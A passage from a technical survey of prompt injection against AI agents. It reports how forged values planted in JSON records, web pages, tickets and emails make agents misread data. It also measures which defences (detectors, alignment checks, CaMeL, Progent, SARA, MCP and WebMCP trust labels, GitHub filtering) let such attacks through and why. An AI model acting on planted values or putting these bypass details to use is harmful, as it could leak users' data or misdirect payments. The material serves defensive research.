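All six models were vulnerable on JSON, with attack success rates from 31.3% to 43.3%. Judging from the percentages, each model faced only about 67 attacks on JSON and 15 on web pages, so a difference of a few points between two models could easily be chance.

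Model choice can matter a great deal on some formats. On web pages, Claude Opus 4.5 fell for the attack about half as often as the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3 Pro about a third as often as Gemini 3 Flash, though GPT-5.2 did no better than its smaller version. Even the best model failed in one case out of three. FPT IS reports the researchers' view that a more capable model won't solve the problem because it reads the page's structure in the same way, but the differences on web pages are too large to dismiss on those grounds.

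Good reading ability didn't protect the models either. GPT-5.2 answered almost every question about web pages correctly when there was no attack, but gave the attacker's answer in every attack.

### Testing a whole agent

Choi and colleagues then added 108 attacks to AgentDojo, covering 96 of its user tasks. Each attack used text in an untrusted field to forge trusted data. Just over half were in the Workspace suite, with 28 in Travel, 16 in Slack and 9 in Banking. They also changed the tool output from YAML to JSON, which they consider more common in real agents. An attack could succeed by changing a tool call, the simulated environment or the agent's final answer.

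With no added defence, 49.1% of the new attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent, compared with 0.2% of the 935 existing AgentDojo instruction injection attacks that were tested.

| Defence | How it works | Success of agent data injection | Utility, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Scans the input for attacks | 50.0% | |
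| AlignmentCheck | Checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% | |
| IsolateGPT | Plans first, then has separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% | |
| Random field names | Adds an unpredictable tag to each key | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| CaMeL without policies | Hides tool output from the planner | 25.0% | |
| CaMeL, normal mode | Also tracks where values came from | 23.1% | |
| Progent | Checks each call against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
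| CaMeL, strict mode | Also tracks the conditions behind each call | 0% | 36.5% |

Instruction injection succeeded no more than 0.7% of the time with any of these defences. This contrast probably overstates the difference between the two kinds of attack. AgentDojo's instruction attacks are public and older, so developers have had time to train models against similar text, whereas the researchers wrote the new attacks for this study.

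### Why most of the defences failed

Meta's Prompt Guard detected 326 of the 935 instruction attacks (34.9%) but none of the 108 new attacks, whose planted data consisted of values that resembled ordinary tool output and contained no suspicious commands. With Prompt Guard in use, 50.0% of the new attacks succeeded. That is one more attack than with no defence, which is not a meaningful difference.

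AlignmentCheck, also from Meta, compares the agent's actions with what the user asked for. But agent data injection leaves the task unchanged, so if the user asks for the maintainer's fix, running a command that seems to come from the maintainer appears to match the request. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the attacks and referred the other 14 to a human. It gave the correct reason for only one referral, so anyone reviewing the other 13 would have been looking for the wrong problem.

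IsolateGPT makes its plan before reading any outside data. The attacks didn't change that plan, but they changed the values the agent used to carry it out. Choi and colleagues suspect that the slight improvement came from giving the separate agents a narrower job, which may have made them attend more closely to the expected format of a response. They didn't test this explanation.

CaMeL without policies keeps the attacker's text away from the planner, but a quarantined model still has to extract values from that text. Like any other model, it can misread a boundary, and the planner's program then uses the wrong value. The extraction step in Yu and colleagues' ParseData could have the same weakness.

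An agent can avoid some of these mistakes by separating the fields before any model reads them. FIDES, for example, can store the sender and the body in separate variables. If code takes the sender directly from the sender field, nothing in the body can replace it. The tests didn't include FIDES, so nobody has measured how much this helps.

Choi and colleagues traced the failures of CaMeL's normal mode to a bug, which they reported to its developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool's response, the value lost its untrusted label, so the policy check didn't block it. The 23.1% therefore reflects the effect of missing labels, and someone would need to repeat the test with corrected code to measure how well the design works.

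Progent blocked an attack when its policy restricted the argument the attacker had changed. More than a fifth of the attacks changed something the policy left open. A developer could write tighter policies, but that takes time for an agent with many tools. The researchers know of no practical way to generate detailed policies automatically with high accuracy.

Strict CaMeL stopped all 108 attacks, but it completed only about 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 for the undefended agent. With a sample of that size, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Some attacks may also have failed because the agent never got far enough with its task for the false value to matter. Still, the result supports the idea that labels can stop agent data injection if they follow every value and the policies are precise. Choi and colleagues say that complete policies would be considerably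 harder to write for a real service than for a benchmark.

Suggested improvements to the weaker defences include training models to separate trusted from untrusted data within a record, training detectors on forged metadata, and adding an output check to verify that the agent read its data correctly. None of these ideas has results yet.

### Random field names

ChatGPT Atlas's random identifiers gave Choi and colleagues the idea for a cheaper defence. Before the model reads a JSON record, software adds the same random six-character tag to each key:

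```json
{
  "sender_q4m8zt": "dana@example.com",
  "subject_q4m8zt": "Thursday's meeting",
  "body_q4m8zt": "Can we start at ten instead of nine?"
}
```

The prompt tells the model to trust only keys that end in the tag. The software chooses the tag while the agent is running, so Dana can't know it when she writes her email. If tags use lower-case letters and digits, there are about 2.2 billion possibilities. For web pages, random identifiers replace the usual numbers.

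The following table shows how this defence and a second one, stripping structural characters from untrusted fields, performed on single records. Each range covers the six models, and the attacker doesn't know the tag or identifier.

| Defence | JSON accuracy | JSON attack success | Web page accuracy | Web page attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2–84.8% | 31.3–43.3% | 97.8–100% | 33.3–100% |
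| Random names or identifiers | 74.1–83.9% | 0–3.0% | 97.8–100% | 0% |
| Stripping characters | 67.9–72.3% | 0–3.0% | 67.2–80.6% | 0–26.7% |

Random names hardly affected the accuracy of the OpenAI and Google models. But Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 7 percentage points on JSON and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 5, so developers should test the defence with the model they plan to use.

On web pages, the protection depended entirely on keeping the identifier secret. When the researchers gave it to the attacker, the attack succeeded 60% to 100% of the time. On JSON, the attack succeeded no more than 3.0% of the time even when the attacker had the right tag, so secrecy can't explain the protection there. The instruction to trust only tagged keys may have made the models read the record more carefully, but the test doesn't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the tag.

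The defence was less effective in the full agent, where 28.7% of the attacks succeeded. Most single-record questions ask for a particular field, and a planted value without the tag doesn't match the requested field. But some AgentDojo tasks require the agent to process an entire list, such as adding up every payment to find how much a user spent in March. Text in one payment's description could look like an extra payment, and the model included it in the total even though its keys didn't have the tag. According to Choi and colleagues, the attacks that still worked against random names followed this pattern.

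Ordinary code could instead parse the record and add up the amount fields, and it would count only the real payments. This would also help when nobody is attacking, as Kate and colleagues' tests showed.

Random names also require keys, so they don't work when a tool returns comments as plain text or Markdown. GitHub's command-line tool, for example, can return comments as plain text.

### Stripping structural characters

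The other defence removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields. It's the most direct way to filter only the fields an attacker can write. It nearly eliminated the attacks on JSON, but up to 26.7% of attacks on web pages still succeeded.

Filtering lowers accuracy because it removes text that a legitimate task may need. Many different characters can mislead a model, so the filter has to strip a wide range of them, whereas a database filter can target the few that its parser treats as special. The stripped characters also appear in web addresses, file paths and other useful text. Depending on the model, accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 17 percentage points on JSON and by 17 to 31 points on web pages. An agent that fixes software would probably lose even more accuracy, because program code is full of such characters.

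Removing a field avoids this problem. If the task doesn't need the body of an email, dropping it or replacing it with a placeholder leaves no text that could seem to contain a boundary. Pasquini and colleagues' log sanitizer works this way, so the misreading that Choi and colleagues describe shouldn't affect the values it replaces.

When the task needs some of the text, code can choose which records the model reads. If a developer wants only the maintainers' fixes, a program can parse the comments, check GitHub's field for each commenter's relationship to the project, and discard every outsider's comment before the model starts reading. GitHub Next's integrity levels allow this kind of selection. This filtering doesn't help if a maintainer has quoted an outsider's text, or if the user wants to know what outsiders are saying.

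### When the label is wrong

An attacker who can write to a field that the developer trusts does not need to disguise anything. A filter for untrusted fields skips the value, and taint tracking labels it as trusted. Even strict CaMeL would allow the value, because its policy check relies on that label.

A wrong trust label can also be worse than no label. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested agents built into web browsers, with attacks placed in a tool's description or in the content the tool returned. One of its defences attached trust labels to tools when they were registered. Attacks in descriptions succeeded slightly more often with these labels than without, because the labels marked malicious tools as trustworthy. The labels made almost no difference to attacks in returned content, which didn't exist when the tools were registered.

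Another defence in the same study replaced returned content with placeholders. This stopped nearly all the attacks in that content, but the agent could still read the tool's name, and it sometimes called a malicious tool because the name suited the task. Two of the stronger defences each let through 2 of 80 attacks. In three of those four runs, the agent had called the malicious tool before there was any returned content to filter.

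*SPILLWAY* (November 2026), a more recent defence, handles misread boundaries well but still depends on correct labels. It uses ordinary code to collect the values of identity fields, such as addresses, from the records that trusted tools return. If the agent takes the target of an action from tool output, *SPILLWAY* normally allows the action only if that target appeared in an identity field and not also in free text. A false sender planted in the body of an email isn't in an identity field, however convincing it looks to the model.

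The design assumes that identity fields contain genuine identities, and its threat model excludes a tool provider that writes attacker-chosen values into them. In AgentDojo, the only short identity value that the attacker controls is the name of one Slack channel. *SPILLWAY* stores the name as a single value, so an address hidden inside it doesn't match any target. A real service can have many more fields like this. A customer database may have an "email" field that looks like an identity field but holds whatever a visitor typed into a web form. *SPILLWAY* would then treat the visitor's address as an acceptable target.

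### When the value is false

A stranger's text can also cause harm when it is labeled correctly and the model reads every boundary correctly. Choi and colleagues distinguish their attack from one in which job applicants hide invented experience in their résumés to influence a model that screens applications. The model correctly treats the text as the applicant's own, but the text is untrue. *SPA* describes a costlier failure, in which the agent follows the user's plan exactly but transfers money to a bank account that an attacker chose.

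Marking the text as data doesn't solve this. *MetaPI* (November 2026), a study of how to build injection benchmarks, points out that Spotlighting tells the model which text is data but doesn't check whether the values in it are correct. Sandwiching, a common defence that repeats the user's request after each tool result, doesn't check them either, and neither does Meta-SecAlign, a model designed to keep outside content separate from the user's instructions. To pay a bill, the model has to use the data in the bill, so a planted correction to a record can change a payment that the user wanted.

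DRIFT, a defence that checks an agent's calls against a plan, has a more specific version of this problem. It also compares each call's arguments with a checklist, which it writes in advance from the user's request and the tools' schemas. If the user hasn't given the account number, the checklist can't contain it. *MetaPI* notes that a call can therefore have the right tool name and satisfy the checklist while carrying a value the attacker supplied.

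A policy can instead restrict where important values come from. *Beyond Instruction Override*, a November 2026 benchmark, tests CaMeL with a trust label on each field of every tool result. Its policies require the arguments that control an action, such as the recipient or amount of a payment, to come from trusted fields. They would reject a payment to a bank account that appears only in a stranger's email, even if the email contained no command.

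An honest supplier's first bill would fail it too. To pay that bill safely, the agent needs something to compare it with, as when Shayoni and colleagues' network agent checked each change against a separate approval record. The agent could check the amount against the company's own purchase order. But the only records of a new supplier's account number may be ones the supplier wrote. In that case, someone has to phone the supplier to confirm it, using a number that didn't come from the email.

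## Who supplies the labels, and can they be believed?

A policy that allows payments only to account numbers from trusted fields requires someone to label which fields are trusted. Researchers do this in a benchmark, but in a real deployment the label could come from the service that returns the record, the developer of the tool that fetches it, the organization running the agent, or a model that infers it.

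| Source of the label | What it knows | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service | Which account wrote each item, and that account's standing | One piece of work that every customer can reuse | A dishonest service can lie, and an honest one may trust people the customer wouldn't |
| The tool's developer | Where the tool gets each field | Work for every tool, and again when the service changes its records | The developer misunderstands the service or forgets a field |
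| The organization | Who can write to its own systems, and what the agent may do | Work for every tool it installs | It can't easily see how a tool fills its fields |
| A model | Whatever text, code or documentation it reads | Little human time, but extra computation | It guesses wrong, sometimes because an attacker misled it |

The service and the tool's developer are often different companies. For Dana's email, the mail provider knows whether the message passed DMARC, while the developer of the mail tool knows whether the sender field includes a display name. Neither would know that a company runs a program that copies text from strangers' emails into its account notes.

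### What MCP can carry

A label also has to accompany the data. The current rules for tools in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), set out in its *Tools* (2026), advise the client (the software on the agent's side) to check structured results against the tool's output schema, as the server does.

The specification includes an example tool that lists users. Its schema describes the identifier, name and email address all as strings, so it doesn't show which of them a person chose. The tool also returns a text copy that puts the names and addresses in one sentence. A client that labeled every structured field correctly would still lose the labels if it gave the model that sentence instead.

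MCP allows annotations on a result's content, but they cover only its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed. The risk annotations apply to the tool. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog explains these four yes/no hints, which date from March 2025. They cover whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside entities.

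The open-world hint is the closest thing to an integrity label, because a client can treat the output of a tool marked open-world as possibly untrusted. But the hint covers the tool's whole output, so a tool that reads GitHub comments has one hint for a comment's number, author and body.

By default, a client should assume that a tool without annotations can make destructive changes and interact with external systems. But many servers omit annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these defaults.

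Developers can put their own labels in a free-form metadata field, as Microsoft did for its experimental version of FIDES. Only a client built to look for those labels will use them.

### Why clients are told to distrust annotations

The specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server could label a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files.

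During the original review of the annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer, another reviewer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog post, most clients trust a server if the user chose to install it.

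A false label does more harm in one direction than the other. If an unknown server wrongly marks its output as untrusted, the agent is more careful than it needs to be. If the server wrongly marks its output as trusted, the agent may act on an attacker's text. A client could allow for this by giving each server a label of its own and joining it with the label the server supplies:

```
label used = client's label for the server ⊔ server's label for the data
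```

An unknown server starts at U, and no claim it makes can raise its data to T. A company's own server starts at T, so its labels for individual fields take full effect, even when they are honest mistakes. For example, if a trusted mail server mistakenly labels the sender's display name T, the result is T.

### What SEP-1913 would add

Changes to MCP begin as Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. GitHub and OpenAI wrote SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, after running into gaps while using MCP in production. It would let a server label the data it returns as well as the tool.

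*SEP-1862* (Morrow, 2025), a related proposal from GitHub, explains why a label on the tool is often too broad. A file-management tool must be labeled destructive even though reading a file is harmless, because a fixed label must cover the worst case. Users then get needless confirmation requests. Under SEP-1862, the client could send its planned arguments and receive a more precise description of the tool before calling it.

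However, a tool call's arguments alone don't establish who wrote the data it returns. A request for the comments on issue 40 looks the same whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote them. SEP-1913 therefore labels the result. Morrow's summary lists labels for sensitive data, private data, data from the open world and suspected malicious activity, along with an attribution. Requests can carry labels too, so a tool that receives data also receives its history. Each item in a mixed result, such as a page of search results, can have its own labels.

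A March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (2026) summarizes how the labels would accumulate during a session. Sensitivity can rise but never fall. A yes/no label applies to the session once any result has it, and attributions add up. Suppose an agent reads a confidential planning document and then a stranger's public issue:

| | Sensitivity | Private | Open world | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
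| Planning document | High | Yes | No | The document |
| Public issue | Low | No | Yes | The issue |
| Session after both | High | Yes | Yes | Both |

If the agent then tried to post a public comment, its software could detect that the session combined private data with a stranger's text and block the comment.

These rules are joins, like those in Denning's lattice, so one outsider's comment marks the session permanently, a drawback they share with the basic tracking planner that Costa and colleagues tested. Labels on single items could prevent this, because the client could remove the outsider's item before the model reads it. But each label would still cover a whole record. In Morrow's summary, nothing separates the name of a comment's author, which GitHub supplies, from the body the outsider wrote.

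### Did the July 2026 revision adopt it?

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which lists the changes in the July 28 revision, includes neither SEP-1913 nor any other trust label. The revision loosened the rules for output schemas, which can now use any keyword from JSON Schema 2020-12.

SEP-1913 was a draft in March, which in the Model Context Protocol process means that it had a sponsor and was under informal review. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a discussion group in April, still listed it as a draft and left open whether tool responses should have annotations at all. By late November, SEP-1913 was still not among the accepted and final proposals in the protocol's index.

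Kapil Sharma of Microsoft submitted an early Python toolkit for SEP-1913 in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It includes code for carrying labels from one tool to the next and checking them against a policy, along with a demonstration clinic server with eight labelled tools.

The July revision also removed MCP's built-in sessions, so each request now travels independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to connect two calls gives the model an identifier to pass back. SEP-1913's rules for accumulating labels would therefore depend on the agent's software to store the labels, because a server can no longer determine from the protocol which earlier calls belong to the same session.

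### Can a website mark its output as untrusted?

WebMCP, the proposed browser standard that lets a website offer tools to an agent, does include such a mark. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to set `untrustedContentHint` on any tool that returns users' posts or external data. Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, implements the hint as a single optional yes/no value for the whole tool, so a shop's review tool would have one mark covering both the reviews and the shop's own product number.

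*WebMCP* is an early draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group. It is not a web standard or formally on the way to becoming one, and Chrome offers the feature as a trial.

In separate advice for agent builders, Chrome for Developers (2026) describes two attacks. A hostile site can hide instructions in its tool definitions, or an honest site can return a hostile comment left by a visitor. The hint helps only with the honest site, since a hostile one can leave it out. An agent should therefore be cautious when the hint is present but shouldn't assume it is safe when the hint is missing.

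Chrome recommends telling the model about the hint in the system prompt and applying Spotlighting to the marked output. It lists the system prompt instruction among its deterministic guardrails, although the instruction works only if the model follows it. Chrome's sample prompt classifies all WebMCP output as untrusted, so it doesn't rely on the site to set the hint.

Honest sites can also mislabel fields. Search Engine Journal notes that the people adding WebMCP tools to a site are usually web or marketing staff, not security staff. They may know that customers write the reviews but not realize that a seller's name is also text written by a stranger.

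### SAMOS: labels set by the developer or administrator

In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, a master's thesis at Brown University, Ntousakis (2026) argues that labelling individual pieces of data is too hard to do at scale. The thesis presents SAMOS, which labels tools instead. All the agent's calls pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its MCP servers that enforces the rules.

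Each tool has two main labels, one for the confidentiality of the data it reads and one for the confidentiality of the places it writes to. Both are either high or low. Optional labels list what the tool may use, such as particular network addresses, folders or programs. The tool's developer supplies the labels, and the administrator who installs it can change them. SAMOS assumes the tools are honest.

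Ntousakis illustrates the system with a known attack on GitHub's MCP server:

1. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public repository.
2. The agent reads the issues, and the gateway marks the session as low.
3. A planted issue leads the agent to look for personal information in the user's private repositories, so that it can publish it in the public one.
4. The agent tries to read a private repository, which is labelled high. The gateway blocks the call because the session is low.

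The rule would also block an honest request to compare a public bug report with private code. Ntousakis suggests that separate agents, each with its own session, could handle data of different sensitivity. The two main labels cover secrecy and don't record who wrote the data. If the planted issue had asked for a harmful change to the public repository, the agent would have read data labeled low and written to a destination labeled low, which those labels allow.

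Even in this example, one label per tool wasn't precise enough. The same GitHub tool reads files from public and private repositories, so the gateway can't use the tool's name to determine which kind of data it will return. Ntousakis proposes either splitting the tool in two or having it return a label with each result. The second option is close to SEP-1913.

The thesis supports SAMOS with this case study and no benchmark results, so it is hard to say how many ordinary tasks the gateway would block. SAMOS also starts a session when a client connects to a server, so under the July revision a gateway would need another way to tell which calls belong together.

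### GitHub: labels from the author's standing

In GitHub's integrity filtering, a program called a guard tags each item using GitHub's records of the author's relationship to the repository. The repository's maintainers choose which of the five levels described earlier is the minimum for each automated job.

GitHub Next keeps the guard separate from the component that makes the decision. That component compares tags as plain strings, and lets the agent read an item only if:

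```
tags the agent requires ⊆ tags on the item
```

To add another service, such as Jira, a developer writes a new guard and changes nothing else. Someone has to understand Jira's records once, and every organization that uses the guard benefits.

Maintainers can correct the level of a single item, or trust everything an outside contractor posts. GitHub's reference guide also describes promoting items with emoji reactions. By default, only reactions from accounts with approved standing count, so a stranger can't promote a comment by liking it. But an issue's author can normally edit it after it has been promoted, and the guide describes no rule that cancels the promotion if the text changes.

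A stolen maintainer account defeats the scheme, because the guard gives the approved level to anything posted from that account. A smaller gap exists before the agent starts, when a job can run ordinary setup steps. The filter for those steps applies the minimum level but not the lists of blocked users and refused items, so a setup step could read text from a blocked collaborator and save it where the agent will find it.

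If maintainers choose no level, the filter requires approved content in public repositories and applies no policy in private ones.

### What the filter removes

Filtering by author works well for an agent that changes code but badly for one that has to read what strangers write. GitHub (2025) announced a related setting called lockdown mode, which shows the agent only content from people who can change the repository's code. GitHub's instructions list jobs for which maintainers can turn it off, including sorting new issues, planning work from them and detecting spam. GitHub's example of an automated maintenance agent lowers the author filter's minimum level so that the agent can read issues from contributors.

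*DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) counts 439 items that the filter removed in one of GitHub's own projects, 430 of them issues. The report links this to the project's jobs, which mainly sorted issues. The filter was withholding the kind of content those jobs existed to process. The count doesn't show how many items were hostile or how many jobs failed because of the filtering, but most of the items were probably ordinary bug reports and requests.

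### Could a model infer the labels?

A model could try to judge each item from its text while the agent runs. GitHub Next considers this only a partial solution, because attackers can reword their text or split it across several fields, and maintainers have to keep adjusting the filter to avoid blocking harmless content. A more basic problem is that text is poor evidence of who wrote it when the attacker chose every word.

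Inferring the labels before the agent goes into service would be safer. Ntousakis proposes this as future work, using a tool's source code, deployment files and runtime behaviour. If the tool's developer is honest, an outsider who can only post comments cannot influence the code. A model could read the code and suggest, for instance, that a field copies the visitor's user agent.

A suggested label could be wrong for a field called "name" if the code passes on whatever another service returns. The developer could check the suggestions with the marker test that Pasquini and colleagues used for logs.

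### One label for the tool, or one for each field?

Labelling an email record's eight fields takes eight decisions, compared with one for labelling a whole tool. But a mail service's tools for listing, searching and opening messages may all return the same kind of record, in which case the developer can label it once and reuse the labels in all three.

Upkeep is a bigger concern. Suppose the mail service adds a "preview" field containing the first line of the body. Labeling the whole tool "untrusted" already covers the new field, but if the developer only lists untrusted fields, the preview would reach the agent as trusted data. Schema validation may not catch the change, since a JSON Schema accepts extra fields unless the developer forbids them. It is safer to list the trusted fields and treat everything else as untrusted, so that forgetting a field makes the agent lose some information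 rather than trust an attacker's text.

Coarse labels block more legitimate tasks. For example, a refund agent's order records might contain an order number from the company's software and shipping notes from the customer. If the whole record has a single untrusted label, a policy that requires a trusted order number would block every refund. Labeling each item wouldn't help, because the number and the notes are in the same item.

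Not every tool needs a label on each field. A tool that fetches web pages can have a single untrusted label, since outsiders write nearly everything it returns. One label per item is enough when an agent should read the maintainers' comments and skip everyone else's. Labelling each field is worth the extra work when a record mixes the service's values with a stranger's and the agent needs one of the service's values for an important action, as with the order number.

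## What limits the harm when a field is labelled wrongly?

Even a careful developer will mislabel some fields. Suppose a support ticket has a "company" field that looks like part of the account record, so the developer labels it trusted, but customers type it themselves. Filters and taint tracking then miss any text planted there. Code outside the model can then limit the harm by checking every action the agent proposes, whatever the model has read.

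### One ticket, four limits

An employee asks an agent to summarize ticket 4410 and save the summary as an internal note. The agent also has tools for searching customer records, sending email and issuing refunds. Text in the company field causes the agent to email another customer's records to an outsider.

The developer can prevent this by fixing the agent's permissions before it reads the ticket. The task needs only two kinds of call, one to read the ticket and one to add a note, so the code refuses to send the email. This check doesn't use the field's label, so it still works when the label is wrong.

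Planted text could still lead the agent to misuse a permitted tool, for example by opening a different customer's ticket, so the code also checks each argument. The agent can read only ticket 4410, and it can add a note only to that ticket and only as an internal note.

Some tasks have to send data somewhere, so the code also limits where it can go. If the employee wants the summary in a chat, the agent can post it only in the support team's channel. Displaying a reply can also leak data. Microsoft describes how an image in a reply can send data to an attacker without a click, because the user's browser contacts the image's server to load it. After a researcher reported the problem, Microsoft blocked this way of sending data, so the protection doesn't depend on detecting the injection.

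Finally, some actions may need a person's approval, which should cover only the exact operation that person saw. If someone approves a $40 refund to the original card, the agent should have to ask again before refunding $400 or using a different card. Shayoni and colleagues tested a similar approval check on network changes.

The code has to check permissions at every call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with five other national cyber agencies, describes an agent that sorts support tickets and whose permissions are checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

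### How Progent expresses the rules

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system for writing and enforcing such rules. Simplified, the rules for the ticket might look like this:

```
allow   read_ticket    when id == 4410
allow   add_note       when ticket == 4410 and visibility == "internal"
forbid  issue_refund
```

Each rule covers one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted recipients. Forbid rules take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. The third line is therefore unnecessary for this task, but a company can put it in a general policy that the rules for individual tasks can't override. When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error so that the agent tries something else.

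Progent stores its rules as JSON Schema, which developers also use to check tool output, but it uses them to check the agent's outgoing calls.

Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. But some tasks need more permissions later. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to the user's Slack account, which requires three more tools.

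The model can propose new rules after a tool call, but it may have read an attacker's text by then. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove statements about every possible value, to test whether the new rules permit anything that the old ones didn't:

```
calls permitted by new rules  ⊆  calls permitted by old rules
```

If this holds, the change only narrows the agent's permissions, and Progent applies it automatically. For example, it could limit Slack messages to the user's own account. Otherwise, the change needs approval. This includes adding the three tools for Alice's list, and it would also include adding the email tool in response to a planted message that asked the agent to forward the inbox. The solver can't distinguish the legitimate request from the malicious one, so the approver has to decide.

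With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% using only the initial rules. Updating the rules lowered the rate to 1.0%, even though the researchers approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. A careful reviewer lowered it to 0%. Only 6% of updates needed approval. Progent did less well in the agent data injection tests by Choi and colleagues.

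Progent doesn't cover attacks that stay within the task's permissions, so Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. Progent also doesn't check the text the agent shows the user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

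### Being led to an action is different from having permission

Fixed rules are hard to write when the agent has to discover what it needs as it works. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), a study from August, presents a system called SARA for such tasks. SARA lets outside text influence what the agent proposes, but the text can't authorize the action. It works in four steps:

1. A model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the permitted operations, along with the objects and recipients they may affect.
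2. A separate model reads each tool result without seeing the user's request. If the text proposes an action, SARA records the action and any arguments it can identify, without judging whether the text is malicious.
3. From then on, SARA reviews every call that would have a real effect, such as sending a message. It reviews a call that only reads data if the call resembles a recorded action and the user's request doesn't settle its arguments.
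4. The agent can make a reviewed call only if the call fits the contract, follows from earlier authorized steps, and has support for every argument.

The user's request, a successful earlier step or a harmless default can support a tool-call argument. An agent can therefore use a file number it found in an authorized search. But if a ticket asks the agent to send a copy to some address, that address doesn't become acceptable just because it later appears in a contacts search.

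The researchers tested SARA against 3,528 attacks on AgentDojo and 5,202 on AgentDyn, using four standard attack wordings. AgentDyn's shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks depend more on information the agent finds along the way. Each cell below gives utility without an attack, then the attack success rate.

| Model and benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 72.5% / 15.8% | 40.9% / 0.11% | 66.7% / 0.06% |
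| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 65.0% / 16.1% | 25.3% / 0.12% | 56.0% / 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 87.7% / 33.3% | 71.7% / 0.28% | 81.2% / 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79.0% / 30.9% | 49.4% / 0.21% | 67.1% / 0.63% |

SARA stopped nearly as many attacks as CaMeL and completed many more tasks. It also reduced attack success to 0.25% or less with three open models and to under 2% with a fourth, the small Llama 3.1 8B.

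In further tests with GPT-4o-mini, attack success rose to about 3% on both benchmarks when the researchers turned off the record of proposed actions. It rose to between 2% and 3% when they allowed calls with an unsupported argument. Removing the history of successful steps hardly changed security, but the agent's task completion rate under attack fell by 10 to 13 percentage points because it could no longer justify the values it had found.

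SARA roughly doubled the text the models had to process. It also offers no formal guarantee, because it relies on models to judge what the user authorized. The four wordings weren't adapted to get past it. A record with a false account number but no proposed action might not trigger a review.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compares fixed rules with defences that rely on a model. The November study covers 13 tasks and 12 tools, including some that change a machine's settings. The strictest rules, called task-bound rules here, permit only what the user's request authorizes and restrict where the agent can send confidential data.

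Two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, were run through 156 attacks for each defence. The table shows how often the model proposed the attacker's action and how often the attack succeeded.

| Defence | 1.5B: proposed | 1.5B: succeeded | 7B: proposed | 7B: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
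| List of permitted tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Stricter argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Task-bound rules | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |

The task-bound rules stopped most attacks even though the models kept proposing them. The detector did even better with the larger model, but the attacks used fixed wordings and none were designed to evade it. Simple and stricter argument checks performed about equally because the attacks also varied little in how they wrote arguments. In a separate test with 33 attacks that wrote arguments in different ways, the simple checks would have admitted 18, the stricter ones 6 and the task-bound rules 1.

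The rules also helped when nobody was attacking. The 1.5B model took an unauthorized action in 40% of ordinary runs, and blocking these mistakes raised its completion rate from 50% to 71%. The 7B model completed 99% of tasks with or without the rules.

These are small models from 2024, so their proposal rates are weak evidence about current models. The task-bound rules also used the same list of authorized actions as the scoring, which partly explains their low failure rate. A real developer would have to write that list without being given the correct answers.

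### What happens when the labels or the reviewer fail?

Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval and taint tracking only in a simulation. They gave each tool a harm score, such as 3 for writing a file and 9 for changing a machine's settings. They assumed a worst case in which the model attempts every attack, and averaged the scores of the most harmful action in each run.

With task-bound rules alone, average harm was 0.69 out of 10. Adding human review of riskier actions after the agent had read untrusted data lowered it to 0.26, but required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. When the simulated taint tracking missed all the untrusted data, harm returned to 0.69, and no severe action got through. In this design, wrongly labelling untrusted data as trusted removes the protection of human review, but the task-bound rules still limit the harm.

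With human review but no rules, a severe action eventually got through in every run. The simulated reviewer caught 90% of bad requests at first, but the compromised model kept submitting requests. Even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs. Automatically refusing everything after one approval request reduced this to 17.3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how people behave, but any reviewer who sometimes makes mistakes is vulnerable to unlimited requests.

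Missing rules increased harm too. When each rule had an 80% chance of being present, the average harm without human review rose from 0.69 to 1.62, and at 40% it reached 5.32. Someone also has to update the rules whenever a tool changes.

### False values and misleading approvals

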